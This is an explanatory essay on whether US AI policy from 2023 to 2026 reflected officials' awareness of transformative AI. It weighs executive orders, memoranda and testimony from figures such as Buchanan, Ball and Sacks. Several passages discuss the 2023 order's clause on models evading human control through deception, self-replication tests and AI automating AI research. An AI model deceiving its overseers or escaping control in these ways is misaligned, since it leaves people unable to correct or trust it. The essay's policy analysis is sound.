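# Did US AI policy from 2023 to 2026 reflect awareness of what transformative AI could do?

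## What awareness of the stakes would mean, and the policy record in brief

The United States government wrote most of its policy on powerful artificial intelligence (AI) between 2023 and 2026, under two presidents with different aims. Joe Biden's administration secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and that October it required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work. Donald Trump revoked that requirement when he returned to office in January 2025 and promised to clear away regulation. In September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Throughout these years the leading companies said publicly that they were trying to build machines that could do most human intellectual work, and many researchers, including some at those companies, warned that such machines might escape human control.

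Observers disagree about what officials thought of transformative AI. Some think that senior people privately expected it within a few years and avoided saying so. Others think the government was oblivious. In October 2026 Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's new AI task force, rejected the charge that the administration was asleep at the wheel (Maria Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Axios, 2026). Both camps are looking at much the same speeches and orders. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use the word "awareness" to mean several different things.

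### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A system that could do only biology and software engineering might transform society without being AGI, while an AGI that cost more to run than people cost to employ might change society little for some time.

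A rapid takeoff is a short period in which AI improves itself so fast that its developer leaves all rivals behind. AI would do the research that improves AI, and each improved version would do the next round of research faster. If these gains compound, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. If they run into limits, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take, rivals catch up. An official who believes in a rapid takeoff therefore has much more reason to treat even a small lead over China as decisive than someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually and spread quickly.

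A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses a narrower term, "covered frontier models", for systems that the director of the National Security Agency designates based on how capable they are at cyber operations.

The official name "Super Intelligence" applies to whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. It does not refer to superintelligence in the technical sense. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, which arguably includes spam filters.

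### Five senses of awareness

An official might be aware of the stakes in any of these senses:

- Having heard the forecasts. The official knows that well-informed people predict AGI within years.
- Finding them plausible. The official gives the predictions enough weight to make planning worthwhile, without necessarily thinking them more likely than not.
- Expecting AGI within one's term of office. Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025 and Trump's second ends on 20 January 2029. AGI in 2028 would have been a successor's problem for the Biden White House, and it would be the Trump White House's own.
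- Believing that it could be catastrophic, whether because people lose control of it or because someone uses it to do enormous harm.
- Acting on that belief, by spending money, staff or political capital in ways that would make little sense if the belief were false.

An official can meet a later item on the list without meeting the earlier ones. For example, someone may think AGI is forty years away and still believe that it could be catastrophic. Action is the hardest item to interpret, because the same belief can push people in opposite directions. Fear of losing control of AGI may lead one official to want to slow its development and another to want to speed it up so that an American company gets there before a Chinese one.

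Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 show that a leader can be aware of the stakes in one sense but not in another. In September he promised to create an "AI Force" and ruled out any slowdown. CBS News's *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported that he also called the fear that AI might become a superintelligence and threaten human existence a hoax. On 4 October he named the leaders of the resulting task force, which was by then called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its purpose was to keep America ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet".

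Trump had clearly heard the forecasts, since he called one such prediction a hoax. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution comes close to the definition of transformative AI, although the words "many say" leave it unclear whether he believes it himself. He gave no date, so the comparison doesn't show whether he expects AGI before 2029. He flatly dismissed the danger of catastrophe, yet his own task force took a modest step to address it. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force agreed at its first official meeting, on 15 October, to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" among its subjects.

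### Four readings of the record

One reading is that officials understood the forecasts, largely believed them, and said less in public than they believed. A second is that they never examined the forecasts, or examined them and found them unconvincing. A third is that officials see the danger and accept it to stay ahead of China. Observers who hold this view point to race framing, the habit of treating AI policy mainly as a contest with China that has a winner and a loser. The fourth is that policy results from factions and interests, so it is a mistake to look for one shared belief behind it.

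These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different senses of awareness and sometimes different people. If officials understood and kept quiet, they held all the relevant beliefs but didn't state them publicly. If they never examined the forecasts, they knew only that the forecasts existed. If they accepted the danger for the sake of the race, they believed catastrophe was possible and responded by going faster. On the factional reading, "the government" doesn't hold beliefs at all. Curi described Trump's Cabinet as fiercely divided over AI in October 2026, and in a government like that, "officials knew" can be true of one office and false of another, or true of 2024 and false of 2025.

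### Weighing words against deeds

Nobody outside government can observe what officials believe, so the evidence is what they say and do. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that has few consequences for the speaker whether or not it is sincere, and is therefore weak evidence of belief. For example, Kupor told Curi in an interview that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else", though her article was largely about their disagreements. A task force leader would say this whether or not the Cabinet was united.

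A costly signal is an action that requires enough sacrifice that people who lacked a given belief would be unlikely to take it. The person who decides must also be the one who makes the sacrifice. A president gives up little by speeding up permits for data centres, since this pleases the companies that build them, but blocking a profitable export angers an industry and perhaps some of his own donors. Signing a voluntary pledge usually requires little sacrifice. According to Stan, Trump called the accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it.

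The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the official holds the belief) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the official does not)

Multiplying the prior odds of the belief by the ratio gives the new odds. Suppose that an official who expects AGI soon would give a speech praising AI with probability 0.9, and that an official who doesn't expect it would do so with probability 0.8. The ratio is about 1.1, so someone who started at 50% should move only to about 53%. Now suppose that the first official would sign an order costing American companies billions with probability 0.3, and the second with probability 0.03. The ratio is 10, and 50% becomes about 91%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the order can be strong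 evidence of belief even though most believers would not sign it, because officials without the belief would be much less likely to sign.

Silence can also be evidence. If believers would keep quiet 60% of the time and unbelievers 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for silence is two-thirds, and an observer who put the chance of belief at 50% should lower it to 40%. But if believers had good reasons to keep quiet and would also do so 90% of the time, the observer would learn nothing from silence. Much of the argument over whether officials knew and said little depends on how strong those reasons were.

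A likelihood ratio compares particular explanations, so an action may help distinguish one pair but not another. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). A president who expected AGI soon might well do this, but so might one who thought of AI as a better laboratory instrument, so the programme is nearly worthless as evidence for one over the other. It is somewhat stronger evidence against the idea that the president had no interest in AI, but hardly anyone holds that view.

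The other caution is against counting the same evidence twice. Stanciuc noted that Trump proposed the name "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations about a week before he signed the order adopting it. The order adds little evidence about his beliefs beyond the speech, because a president who had just proposed a name publicly was likely to adopt it whatever he thought about AGI.

### Offices and dates

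Biden was president until 20 January 2025. Jake Sullivan was his national security adviser for the whole term, and Ben Buchanan was a White House special adviser on AI.

JD Vance is Trump's vice president. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is the president's science adviser. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he wrote the AI Action Plan, the administration's main policy document of July 2025, with David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Curi reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, were reportedly wary of new regulation and of anything that might slow development.

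Sacks's position is the easiest to misdate. He entered the White House in 2025 as special adviser for AI and crypto, which the press called "AI and crypto czar." He was a special government employee, a temporary category. Senator Warren's office (2025) explained in a September 2025 letter about his service that such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, counting every day on which they receive pay or do more than trivial work. Mitchell (2026) explained in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks did not serve his days consecutively, which is how a 130-day appointment could stretch over more than a year.

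On 26 March 2026 Sacks said that his time was up. Reuters reported that he was stepping down as czar and would co-chair, with Kratsios, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts that makes recommendations. Sacks kept much of his influence. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September he was still talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation. ("Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe.) Sacks therefore spoke as the White House official responsible for AI until 26 March 2026, and as an adviser after that. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, continued Sacks's approach inside the White House after March, but he too had left by the time Curi wrote.

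The title of AI czar has since passed informally to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee held his confirmation hearing in July 2026, so he was still new to the post when Trump chose him on 4 October to lead the "Super Intelligence Force". The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune. Vance and Bessent also sit on it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

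Most of the period's main policy events are acts of the president or his departments. An executive order directs federal agencies using only powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Congress has mostly debated rather than legislated. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At the end of November Congress was still weighing federal rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

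| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump, three days after revoking Order 14110, signs Executive Order 14179 on "removing barriers" to American AI leadership |
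| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order on a national policy framework for AI, directed against state AI laws |
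| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government early access to frontier models |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence"; technology executives sign a voluntary accord |
| 15 October 2026 | The "Super Intelligence Force" adopts its charter and begins a 120-day term |
| December 2026 | The task force's term, which ends in February 2027, is still running |

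## The view that officials understood the stakes and said less than they believed

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after Joe Biden left office, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Few people were better placed to describe what that White House expected. The case that officials expected AGI but didn't say so plainly relies heavily on what Buchanan told Klein.

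Buchanan defined AGI as a system that can do almost any mental task a person can do, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* puts his estimate at a few years, probably within Trump's second term. In the exchange Marcus quotes, Klein gave the more specific figure of two to three years, and Buchanan responded by calling for "intellectual humility".

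The word "knows" in the title is stronger than anything Buchanan is quoted as saying. He described drawing the lines on the graph and concluding that the technology was coming soon, an extrapolation that people outside government could also make. Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero, and argued that AI companies, whose valuations depend on the idea, had fooled many officials who were not technical experts. If Marcus is right about the companies, Buchanan's testimony is still evidence that officials believed the technology was coming soon, but they took that belief from the companies.

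Buchanan thought AGI would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities", and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. He and Klein discussed policies including export controls on chips and investment in infrastructure. He defended safety regulation by arguing that it had helped the early railways. The government was actively preparing for AGI, according to Marketing AI Institute's summary of his account, but he expected the new administration to make many of the decisions over the next couple of years.

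### Sullivan's warnings and Biden's worries

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two warnings about AI in his last week in office. When he had to name the greatest threat facing the next administration at a White House briefing on 13 January 2025, he said that China or Russia would be easy answers and chose the speed at which AI was going to transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). With three days left, he telephoned two reporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarised his message as a warning that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. He wanted a new relationship between the government and AI companies but could not say what form it should take. He said it might mean regulation and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that", and that some of the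 smartest people he knew were still working on the answer.

Axios noted that Sullivan had rarely spoken with such urgency in more than a decade of public life. Yet the dangers he listed in his own words were the spread of lethal weapons, the loss of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation, and none of these requires AGI. The article's most dramatic language, such as "God-like powers", came from the reporters. Sullivan also said that he was not "an AI doomer". By August 2025 he was sorting AI's risks into security, economic, social and existential ones, in a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours republished as *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argued that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the grave dangers. These later statements are blunter, but they can't show what he thought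 while in office.

The Axios article also contains an unusually direct report of a gap between what Biden's officials said in public and in private. His senior aides did have concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in background conversations they said they calculated every move to keep China from winning. So they were franker in private about wanting to beat China at AI, which someone can badly want without expecting AGI.

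Biden's own interest in AI is well documented, though it seems to have had more ordinary causes. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that he told his staff they could not "move at a normal government pace". His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, as did his science advisers. A 30-minute session to finalise the October 2023 order ran to 70 minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, recalled that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. These led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. Reed also said that Biden found "plenty more to worry about" when he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

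Only the film in this account involves an AI escaping control. The rest concerns fraud and deception by people. Biden's aides also told these stories just before he signed the order, when they had good reason to present him as curious and alarmed. The account is decent evidence that he thought AI was important, but it gives very little indication of whether he expected AGI.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

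Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its main reporting rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covered "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. According to the order, such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

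Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They had to disclose who held the model's weights, the most important of those learned numbers, and how they guarded them against theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the government issued testing guidance, these reports had to cover any tests a company had run on certain dangers, including whether a model could replicate itself.

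The department was to decide which models the rule covered. In the meantime the rule applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The two thresholds fit together:

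10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40% of that, the same job would take about a month. The government therefore learned from the cluster rule who had the equipment for a reportable training run, and from the model rule who was planning one.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can count it before there is a model to test. That makes it attractive to someone who expects larger models to have abilities nobody has seen yet.

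The reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. The order used the law only to demand information, and the rule gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or forbid the training or release of a model. A separate provision, based on emergency powers against foreign hackers, required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

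### The 2024 memorandum

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), issued on 24 October 2024, was more direct about where the technology was heading. It named better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and growing training data as the forces behind recent progress, and said that they "show little sign of abating". It concluded that AI might continue to become more powerful and more general. Buchanan described the same extrapolation to Klein four months later.

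The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, the government's main contact with AI developers for safety testing. Within 180 days the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The testing was voluntary for the companies. The memorandum also had a classified annex, which covered hostile countries' use of AI among other matters, so officials may have said more in secret than in the published text.

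| Provision | Document | What it suggests about its drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models that could evade human control by deception | 2023 order | They took seriously the possibility of systems acting against their operators |
| Tests of whether a model can automate the building of other dangerous models | 2024 memorandum | They took seriously the possibility of AI doing AI research |
| Reports on tests for self-replication | 2023 order | Probably concern about autonomous AI, though ordinary malware also copies itself |
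| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Both | They expected powerful tools, not necessarily AGI |
| Protection of model weights | 2023 order | Either fear of powerful AI or concern for valuable trade secrets |
| Faster visas for skilled workers, simpler government purchasing | 2024 memorandum | Ordinary competition with other countries |
| Rules on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and collective bargaining | 2023 order | Ordinary technology and labour policy |

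The deception clause is the hardest to explain as ordinary technology policy. A loan-scoring program can be biased or unreliable, but it doesn't hide what it is doing from the bank. The clause on automating other models comes close to describing the first step of a rapid takeoff. Neither idea is prominent. The opening section of the 2023 order lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, while AI that evades human control first appears in the third part of a definition. One would expect this if the drafters believed more than they wanted to emphasise, but also if many offices had each inserted their own concerns into a long order.

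Both clauses required very little. A test for self-replication takes few resources, so a drafter who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2030 would include it as readily as one who thought AGI nearly certain by then. The clauses are therefore good evidence that some officials found the forecasts plausible, but weak evidence that they expected AGI soon. The two documents are also not wholly independent, because the 2023 order required the memorandum, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out.

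### Klein's objection

Klein argued to Buchanan that if officials really believed the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, they would have done much more than ask for safety data and restrict chip exports. A commenter in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of the interview on the LessWrong forum, argued that the companies were openly promising to build something that would upend the balance of power, and that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action. Since the government had taken none, the commenter concluded that it "hasn't a clue".

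Defenders can reply that the president lacked the legal power to do more. Boak and O'Brien reported in October 2023 that Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI safeguards, and an executive order can use only existing law. This explains why the order demanded reports and created no licences, but the Defense Production Act gave Biden broader powers than he used. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, has conceded that a president could in principle use the act's "priorities authority" to commandeer computing power. A president who expected AGI within three years could also have made legislation on it his central demand of Congress, which would have required political capital but no new legal authority.

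Buchanan cited uncertainty, saying it was consistent to believe the technology was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Marcus first read this as doubt about the date. Klein then told him by email that Buchanan may have meant doubt about what to do, which fits Sullivan's admission that clever people were still looking for an answer. Doubt about what to do is a good reason to avoid steps that would be hard to reverse, such as nationalising the companies or banning their research, but not to delay hiring experts, paying for safety research and planning for emergencies, which would be useful in most futures. The administration did some of these things, and people who accept Klein's objection think it should have done far more.

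The election explains late 2024 better than it explains 2023. Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the vote. The 180-day deadline for testing two models fell on 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency, and even the 90-day tasks came due two days after he left office. If Kamala Harris had won, her officials would probably have carried them out. Instead, Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, and three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, as the Federal Register records. The 2023 order, by contrast, had set deadlines of 90 to 365 days, all within Biden's term, so the administration could have followed it with something more ambitious before leaving office. Some of its members seem to agree. The interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* reported that former Biden officials wished they had been more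 conscious of how little time they had left.

The last reply is that officials feared sounding alarmist, and they did have reasons to. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing the White House to concentrate on AI's present harms. The investor Marc Andreessen called his meetings with the administration "absolutely horrifying" and said he feared that it might strangle AI start-ups. Sullivan was careful to say that he was no doomer even while warning of catastrophe. These examples show that candour would have been unpopular, but the evidence here includes no memo or recollection of an official who wanted to say that AGI was coming and held back for fear of ridicule.

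Critics on the left think Klein asked the wrong question. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of existing AI, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations helped American companies race towards AGI. On this account, belief in AGI did change policy, by making officials more willing to help the industry. That is possible, but a government that only wanted American firms to beat Chinese ones would have acted in much the same way.

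### Dean Ball's account of the Trump White House

Ball provides the most detailed insider testimony on the Trump side. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 and left in August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio were the AI Action Plan's senior authors, but Ball says he was in charge of the text for most of the drafting, which meant he decided what to do when agencies asked for conflicting changes.

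In June 2026, Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had written the plan both for Washington as it was in 2025 and for the same people in the near future, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled" (more convinced that AGI is coming). He hoped that they would then reread the plan and understand it differently. He cited a passage about the military taking over the country's data centres in a national crisis, which he thought readers had missed because its wording was so dull. He would have liked to say more about how to govern dangerous AI, but left it out partly because such ideas were hard to raise inside the administration.

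This is a first-hand description of someone in government who expected AGI and deliberately avoided the subject in writing. Zvi, an outside reader, noted in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, a blog post written when the plan came out, that the plan never mentioned AGI or superintelligence. He concluded that the people who wrote it were trying to prepare for AGI as best they could without saying so.

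Ball's explanation for the silence, however, counts against the idea that his superiors shared his views. He said he wrote in code because the people around him did not think as he did. In his 2025 exit interview with Statecraft, he called many of his colleagues "pre-paradigmatic" on AI, meaning they had no settled way of thinking about it, and said the White House chief of staff looked about ten days ahead. In 2026 he estimated that about 20 people were building the government's rules for advanced AI and that 15 of them lacked much background in the subject. He thought lower-level staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well, while Cabinet secretaries reacted to events. He said that senior officials began reinventing some of the plan's ideas after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them in the spring of 2026. They would probably not have needed to do so if they had already privately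 understood those ideas.

Ball also described a hiring process that makes officials' public statements harder to interpret. Interviewers asked recruits to predict Trump's position on issues they had never discussed with him, and to explain their reasoning. Staff chosen this way will tend to say what they think Trump would say, so their silence about AGI may reflect a guess about his views more than their own views.

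### The problem with former insiders

Hindsight affects all this testimony, because people who learn how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. Ball said in 2026 that the world had developed much as he had figured, with models capable of frightening cyberattacks arriving roughly on schedule, and that he had predicted much of this publicly. He also admitted that some things had surprised him, such as the popularity of coding agents. The best protection against hindsight is a document written before the outcome was known. For Buchanan, there is the 2024 memorandum, which made the same argument about continuing progress while he was still in the White House. For Ball, there is a post in which Zvi identified the plan's unstated purpose almost a year before Ball described it in these terms. Ball has also said that he wrote a letter to himself before he entered government, which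 would be even better evidence of what he expected.

Self-justification is harder to correct for. A former official accused of doing too little has an obvious reason to say that he saw what was coming and laid the groundwork. Ball's interests became more complicated in June 2026, when he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team working on frontier AI policy (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI benefits if people think its technology is world-changing. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, also points out that Ball has long supported federal preemption of state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying aims. Still, his description of the plan's hidden purpose matches what Zvi saw in 2025, before Ball worked at OpenAI.

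Witnesses also tend to let their own views stand in for their colleagues'. Buchanan was one adviser, and an interview with him became a claim about what "the government" knows. Another commenter on the LessWrong discussion objected that a government is too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, though particular people and teams within it may. Outsiders make the same mistake. Marcus argued that belief in imminent AGI was common among people in high positions, and wrote that he imagined Sacks held it because Sacks was a friend of Elon Musk. The Axios reporters wrote that they knew of nobody in power in AI or governance who disagreed with Sullivan about the stakes, but officials who don't think about AI are less likely to call reporters about it. Testimony also goes out of date. Ball had worked in the White House before the influence of Sacks and Krishnan passed to others. In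 June 2026, as that change was happening, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) put the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, first on its list of the people now in charge.

Some of Ball's former colleagues now dispute how much he mattered there. Three anonymous officials told the New York Post that he was a junior-to-mid-level analyst who had exaggerated his part in the plan and whose ideas they regularly ignored, according to a summary by SmarterX. The administration had by then fallen out with him. In July 2026 Emil Michael called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", while Sacks questioned whether he was promoting rules that would benefit his new employer (Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026)). In July 2025, before the falling-out, the conservative activist Christopher Rufo had publicly congratulated Ball, alongside Sacks and Krishnan,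 on one of the orders that accompanied the plan, which suggests he was more than a minor analyst. But if the three officials are right, the plan's coded passages are even weaker evidence of what senior people believed, because Ball says he wrote those passages and senior people were not listening to him.

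## The view that officials never examined the AGI forecasts, or examined and rejected them

The charge that officials were oblivious to AGI can mean that they never examined the forecasts, or that they examined them and judged them wrong. Either can lead to similar policy, since neither gives an official much reason to prepare. But an official who rejected the forecasts has an argument that other people can evaluate.

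### What officials had heard

The nearest thing to a figure for officials' technical knowledge is Dean Ball's estimate that 15 of the 20 or so people building the government's rules for advanced AI lacked much background in it. Other observers offer impressions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Dave Kasten, whose Washington acquaintances treat him as their "AI policy friend", wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that the model had failed. His example was someone who couldn't use one model at work because of their employer's rules and used another at home out of habit. Zvi quoted these remarks in *GPT-5* and complained that Washington was rapidly deciding, because of one badly managed launch, that AGI was no longer a worry.

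Kasten's acquaintances may have known little about what the models could do, but they must have heard some of the forecasts, because they would only have seen GPT-5 as a failure if they had expected more of it. Kasten was also describing only people he knew, and a survey of officials' expectations would be far better evidence than his impressions or Ball's.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent the incoming Trump team a written briefing on AGI, titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. SCSP must have finished it in January 2025, since it cites an essay that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published that year, and Trump was still president-elect. SCSP compared AGI to electrification and told the team that "the next level of AGI" was expected within the year.

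That phrase means less than it seems to. SCSP used a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that already classed the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. The next level is a system that matches a typical skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks. SCSP acknowledged that "virtuoso" AGI, a higher level, had not arrived.

The memo still recommended several crash programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a world-class AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI czar. It also recommended that the National Security Council prepare options for destroying or delaying AGI systems that rivals turned against the United States. The dangers it listed were mainly theft, sabotage and weapons in hostile hands. It did not discuss a system escaping its makers' control, so a reader who learned about AGI only from this memo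 would have seen it as a contest with China.

The memo doesn't prove that anyone on the transition team read it, but the team had other ways to hear the forecasts. Elon Musk, then close to Trump, had predicted in 2024 that AI could surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025, and in 2023 he had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, as Fortune (2024) reported when Trump appointed David Sacks. Ball, who drafted much of the AI Action Plan, took the possibility of superintelligence seriously, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025. Some Cabinet secretaries and many members of Congress may not have known about the forecasts, but the people who ran AI policy in the White House did.

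### Sacks's argument of August 2025

On 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5, Sacks explained in a 600-word post on X why he rejected the forecasts. Axios summarised the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks began with the prediction he wanted to refute. "Doomer narratives", he wrote, relied on a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself into a godlike superintelligence. He gave three observations against this:

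- The leading models were clustering around similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies kept leapfrogging one another with new versions, which he thought shouldn't be possible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff.
- Models were specialising in coding, mathematics or a particular personality, whereas the theory called for a single model that knew everything.

Sacks also argued that AI still depended on people. Models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they did not choose their own goals. People had to give them context, prompt them heavily, verify their output and repeat the process before a business got much value. He used this to argue that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He did not make the connection, but this also counts against a rapid takeoff. If people must check every step, AI can speed up research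 only as fast as they can check it.

He thought this was good news because five American companies were competing at the frontier and open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, so no single company or agency could control the technology. He wrote that the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and that competition made that harder.

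Sacks added the caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that nothing guaranteed capabilities would stay decentralised. For example, he wrote, the market could shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. He didn't mention the possibility that AI would begin to speed up AI research.

Doubting that AGI was imminent was not unusual that August. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it made the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, less likely. Zvi, one of Sacks's most persistent critics, explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* that he had modestly lengthened his timelines because he had not seen very large jumps in capability. He still called it "crazy" to claim to know that AGI would not come soon.

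Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. After GPT-5 came out, he dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. His definition of winning the race with China also did not require anyone to build AGI. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports him telling an Axios conference on 17 September 2025 that the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications.

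Krishnan doubted AGI but still took seriously what new models could do. Before he left at the end of June 2026, he helped broker deals giving the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. But he opposed licensing. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times, referring to the US drug regulator, in an interview covered in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. Someone who expects models to become dangerous hacking tools can hold all these positions without expecting AGI.

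The opinions of Sacks and Krishnan mattered because the two produced the AI Action Plan, according to Fortune (2025). Zvi warned against attributing the administration's policies to disappointment with GPT-5. Months before the model appeared, the administration had struck its chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and Sacks had been describing the race in terms of market share. GPT-5 therefore did not create those policies, but Sacks may have doubted the forecasts well before August and used GPT-5 as a convenient illustration.

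### Whether Sacks changed his mind

Before he joined the government, Sacks called AGI a potential successor species that might replace humanity. The remark seems to show that he took AGI very seriously, and it is hard to reconcile with a post about a year later in which he called AGI overhyped.

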